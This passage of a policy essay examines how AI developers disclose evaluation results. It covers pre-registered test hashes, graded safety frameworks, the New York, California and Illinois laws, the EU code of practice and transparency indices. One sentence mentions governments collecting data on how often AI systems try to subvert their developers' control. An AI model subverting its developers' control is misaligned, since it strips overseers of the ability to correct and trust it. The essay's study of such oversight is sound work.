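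A dishonest company could post hashes of 20 different predictions and later reveal only the correct one. To guard against this, a rule could require companies to post every hash in one public log, with a deadline for revealing the file. Readers could then count any file not revealed by then against the company. The log would not expose tests that a company never registered, which only someone with access to its records could find.

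### What companies promise in their safety frameworks

Outsiders with that kind of access may still be unable to publish what they find. Many developers have a safety framework, a policy on how they will test for and manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, taken mostly from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

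None of the 12 companies committed in its framework to letting external evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, so all scored zero on this criterion, one of the most relevant to outside readers. Scores were higher for sharing the company's own results, with Anthropic at 77%, OpenAI and Microsoft at 64%, and Google DeepMind at 43%, though some companies scored zero.

The grades describe written promises, and a company can do more than it promises. Anthropic has since let six METR staff publish assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. But a company can end an arrangement with one evaluator more easily than a public commitment to all evaluators.

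Most frameworks were also vague about when the company would test its models. Seven of the 12 scored 10% or less on testing frequency, while Anthropic got full marks for setting intervals by both time and computing power. Naver, a South Korean company, promised to test every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. Regular tests help measure the pace of progress, because a company that can pick its own dates can wait for a model that produces the trend it wants to show.

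A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%. Better promises therefore seem possible, although no company has tried that combination and it might be expensive.

### The US state laws

These frameworks now have legal force in some places. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework and follow it.

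When such a company releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments its framework calls for, their results, and the extent of third-party involvement. It can do this in a system card. The law requires only summaries, so a company can comply without publishing transcripts, scores for individual tasks or a list of abandoned tests. Because the company writes the framework, it also has a lot of control over which assessments it must report.

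The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers only a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, through weapons, autonomous crime or cyberattacks, or a model escaping control. The law therefore doesn't require companies to publish most of the evidence about the pace of AI progress, such as scores in mathematics and coding or the number of open problems a model failed to solve.

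New York has different rules for unreleased models. By default, every three months a large developer must send a state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law. From 2028 the office will publish an annual report with anonymised information about safety incidents, but it does not have to include test results. The office may therefore learn more about a company's internal models than before without the public learning anything new.

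Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers will therefore usually know that something is missing and roughly why. But the trade secret exemption is broad, and could cover the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

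The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable. A true statement can mislead by leaving something out, so the ban could in principle cover some selective disclosure. A court might have to consider wording like that in Anthropic's August risk report, which METR found understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. Such a case would be difficult to prove without the private evidence.

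California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) says the law requires developers to publish frameworks and transparency reports and to share assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers send summaries of the assessments that cover internal use of their models to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A California State Assembly committee analysis described the bill as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. New York's later law ended up similar, partly because lawmakers removed a requirement for third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

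Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The bill also sets rules for the auditor's access and for publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification.

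An auditor with access to a company's records could find tests that no hash or checklist would reveal, but the audit checks whether the company complied with its own framework. The auditor can look for missing tests of hacking ability if the framework requires the company to report all of them, but a company that commits only to reporting "relevant" results may pass after leaving out most of them.

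This gives companies a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues had already found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. New York's law partly addresses this by requiring a company to publish any major change to its framework, with its reasons, within 30 days, though the company can still make the change.

### The EU and the US federal government

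The EU AI Act requires evaluations and adversarial testing of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice and giving their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Under the code's safety chapter, they also send the office a report on each model. The report includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more.

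Of the four systems, only the EU's routinely gives anyone outside the company some of the raw results. Random samples are especially useful because the company can't choose only the impressive ones. But the results go to the regulator, and companies are expected under the code to publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may also remove sensitive commercial information from it.

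| Rules | What the public gets | What the government gets | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework and summaries of risk results | Summaries about internal use | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | Framework and summaries of risk results | Summaries about internal use | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Framework and summaries of risk results | Summaries about internal use | Annual compliance audit from 2028 |
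| EU code of practice | Summaries where needed | Full framework, model report and samples | External evaluators, with exceptions |

The penalties also differ a lot. New York and Illinois can each fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the first fine would be at most 0.01% of that revenue. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) reports that since August the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of global turnover, which would be $300 million for the same company. A company with an embarrassing result may prefer the American fine to the bad publicity of disclosing it.

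An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the US federal government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that it works as a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders can't tell what the testers looked for or how hard they looked, so a model's release after this testing is weak evidence that it passed any particular test.

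### Objections to more disclosure

Companies can reasonably object to some kinds of disclosure because of the work involved. They write model reports quickly, often just before a launch, and checking transcripts for release adds to the work. But many of the details that Reed and colleagues found missing were easy to supply. The number of questions and the human experts' scores are often in the paper that introduced the benchmark, and McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template. The extra work is also a weaker excuse for the largest companies than for small ones, which the state laws mostly exempt from reporting results.

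Publishing test questions can spoil a test, but a company can disclose a lot without publishing them. Truong and colleagues point to the SAT, the American college admissions exam, whose owner keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. The comparison is imperfect because an AI company could log every question, while students can remember only a few. Reed and colleagues argue that publishing a single example creates little risk of contamination.

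A developer can have good security reasons to keep details of a test involving a dangerous pathogen secret. It could still publish an example with the pathogen's name removed, or show the full details to an independent body and publish that body's statement. STREAM gives the same credit for such a statement as for publishing the details. Readers then have to trust the independent body, but that is easier than trusting a company to describe its own secret test.

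The hardest objection to answer is that disclosure helps rivals, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's report. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments collect sensitive figures in confidence and possibly publish only industry totals. These figures might include how companies divide their computing power or how often AI systems try to subvert their developers' control.

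Totals protect companies' figures less well when few companies report. If only two report, each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. A total also hides differences between companies, such as whether one is speeding up while the others are not. It would still be useful for judging the pace of the whole field, which no company can measure from its own records.

Some people reasonably worry that standards will turn into box-ticking, since a company can fill in every field for a test that measures nothing important. Audits can have the same weakness. According to Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic's framework promised roughly annual outside reviews of whether the company had followed its procedures, but not of whether the outcomes were good. Still, a completed form gives critics something specific to challenge, and Dhar and colleagues propose a procedure that would oblige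 the company to answer those challenges.

### Whether disclosure has improved

Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed, but they graded only three reports from a few months of 2025 and did not measure a trend. Some disclosures have improved since then. Arena now states openly that companies can test several variants, and OpenAI said in October 2026 that its 372 mathematical results came from about 4,000 problems, a number it had not given in August. Critics had complained publicly about both omissions, which suggests that pressure can improve disclosure even without a law.

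Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their models, including training data, computing power and evaluations. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Part of that fall may have occurred because the researchers changed some of the questions and added companies, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If the new companies were more secretive than the old ones, they would have lowered the average even if no company had become less open. Comparing only the companies and questions that appeared in both years would show more clearly whether openness fell.

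It is also too early to credit the state laws with much. By early December 2026, California's had been in force for 11 months and the others had not yet taken effect. Grading the same three companies' 2026 reports against STREAM would be a reasonable early test, because the spring 2025 grades provide a baseline from before any of these laws applied. Also grading companies that sell no models in California would make the test stronger.
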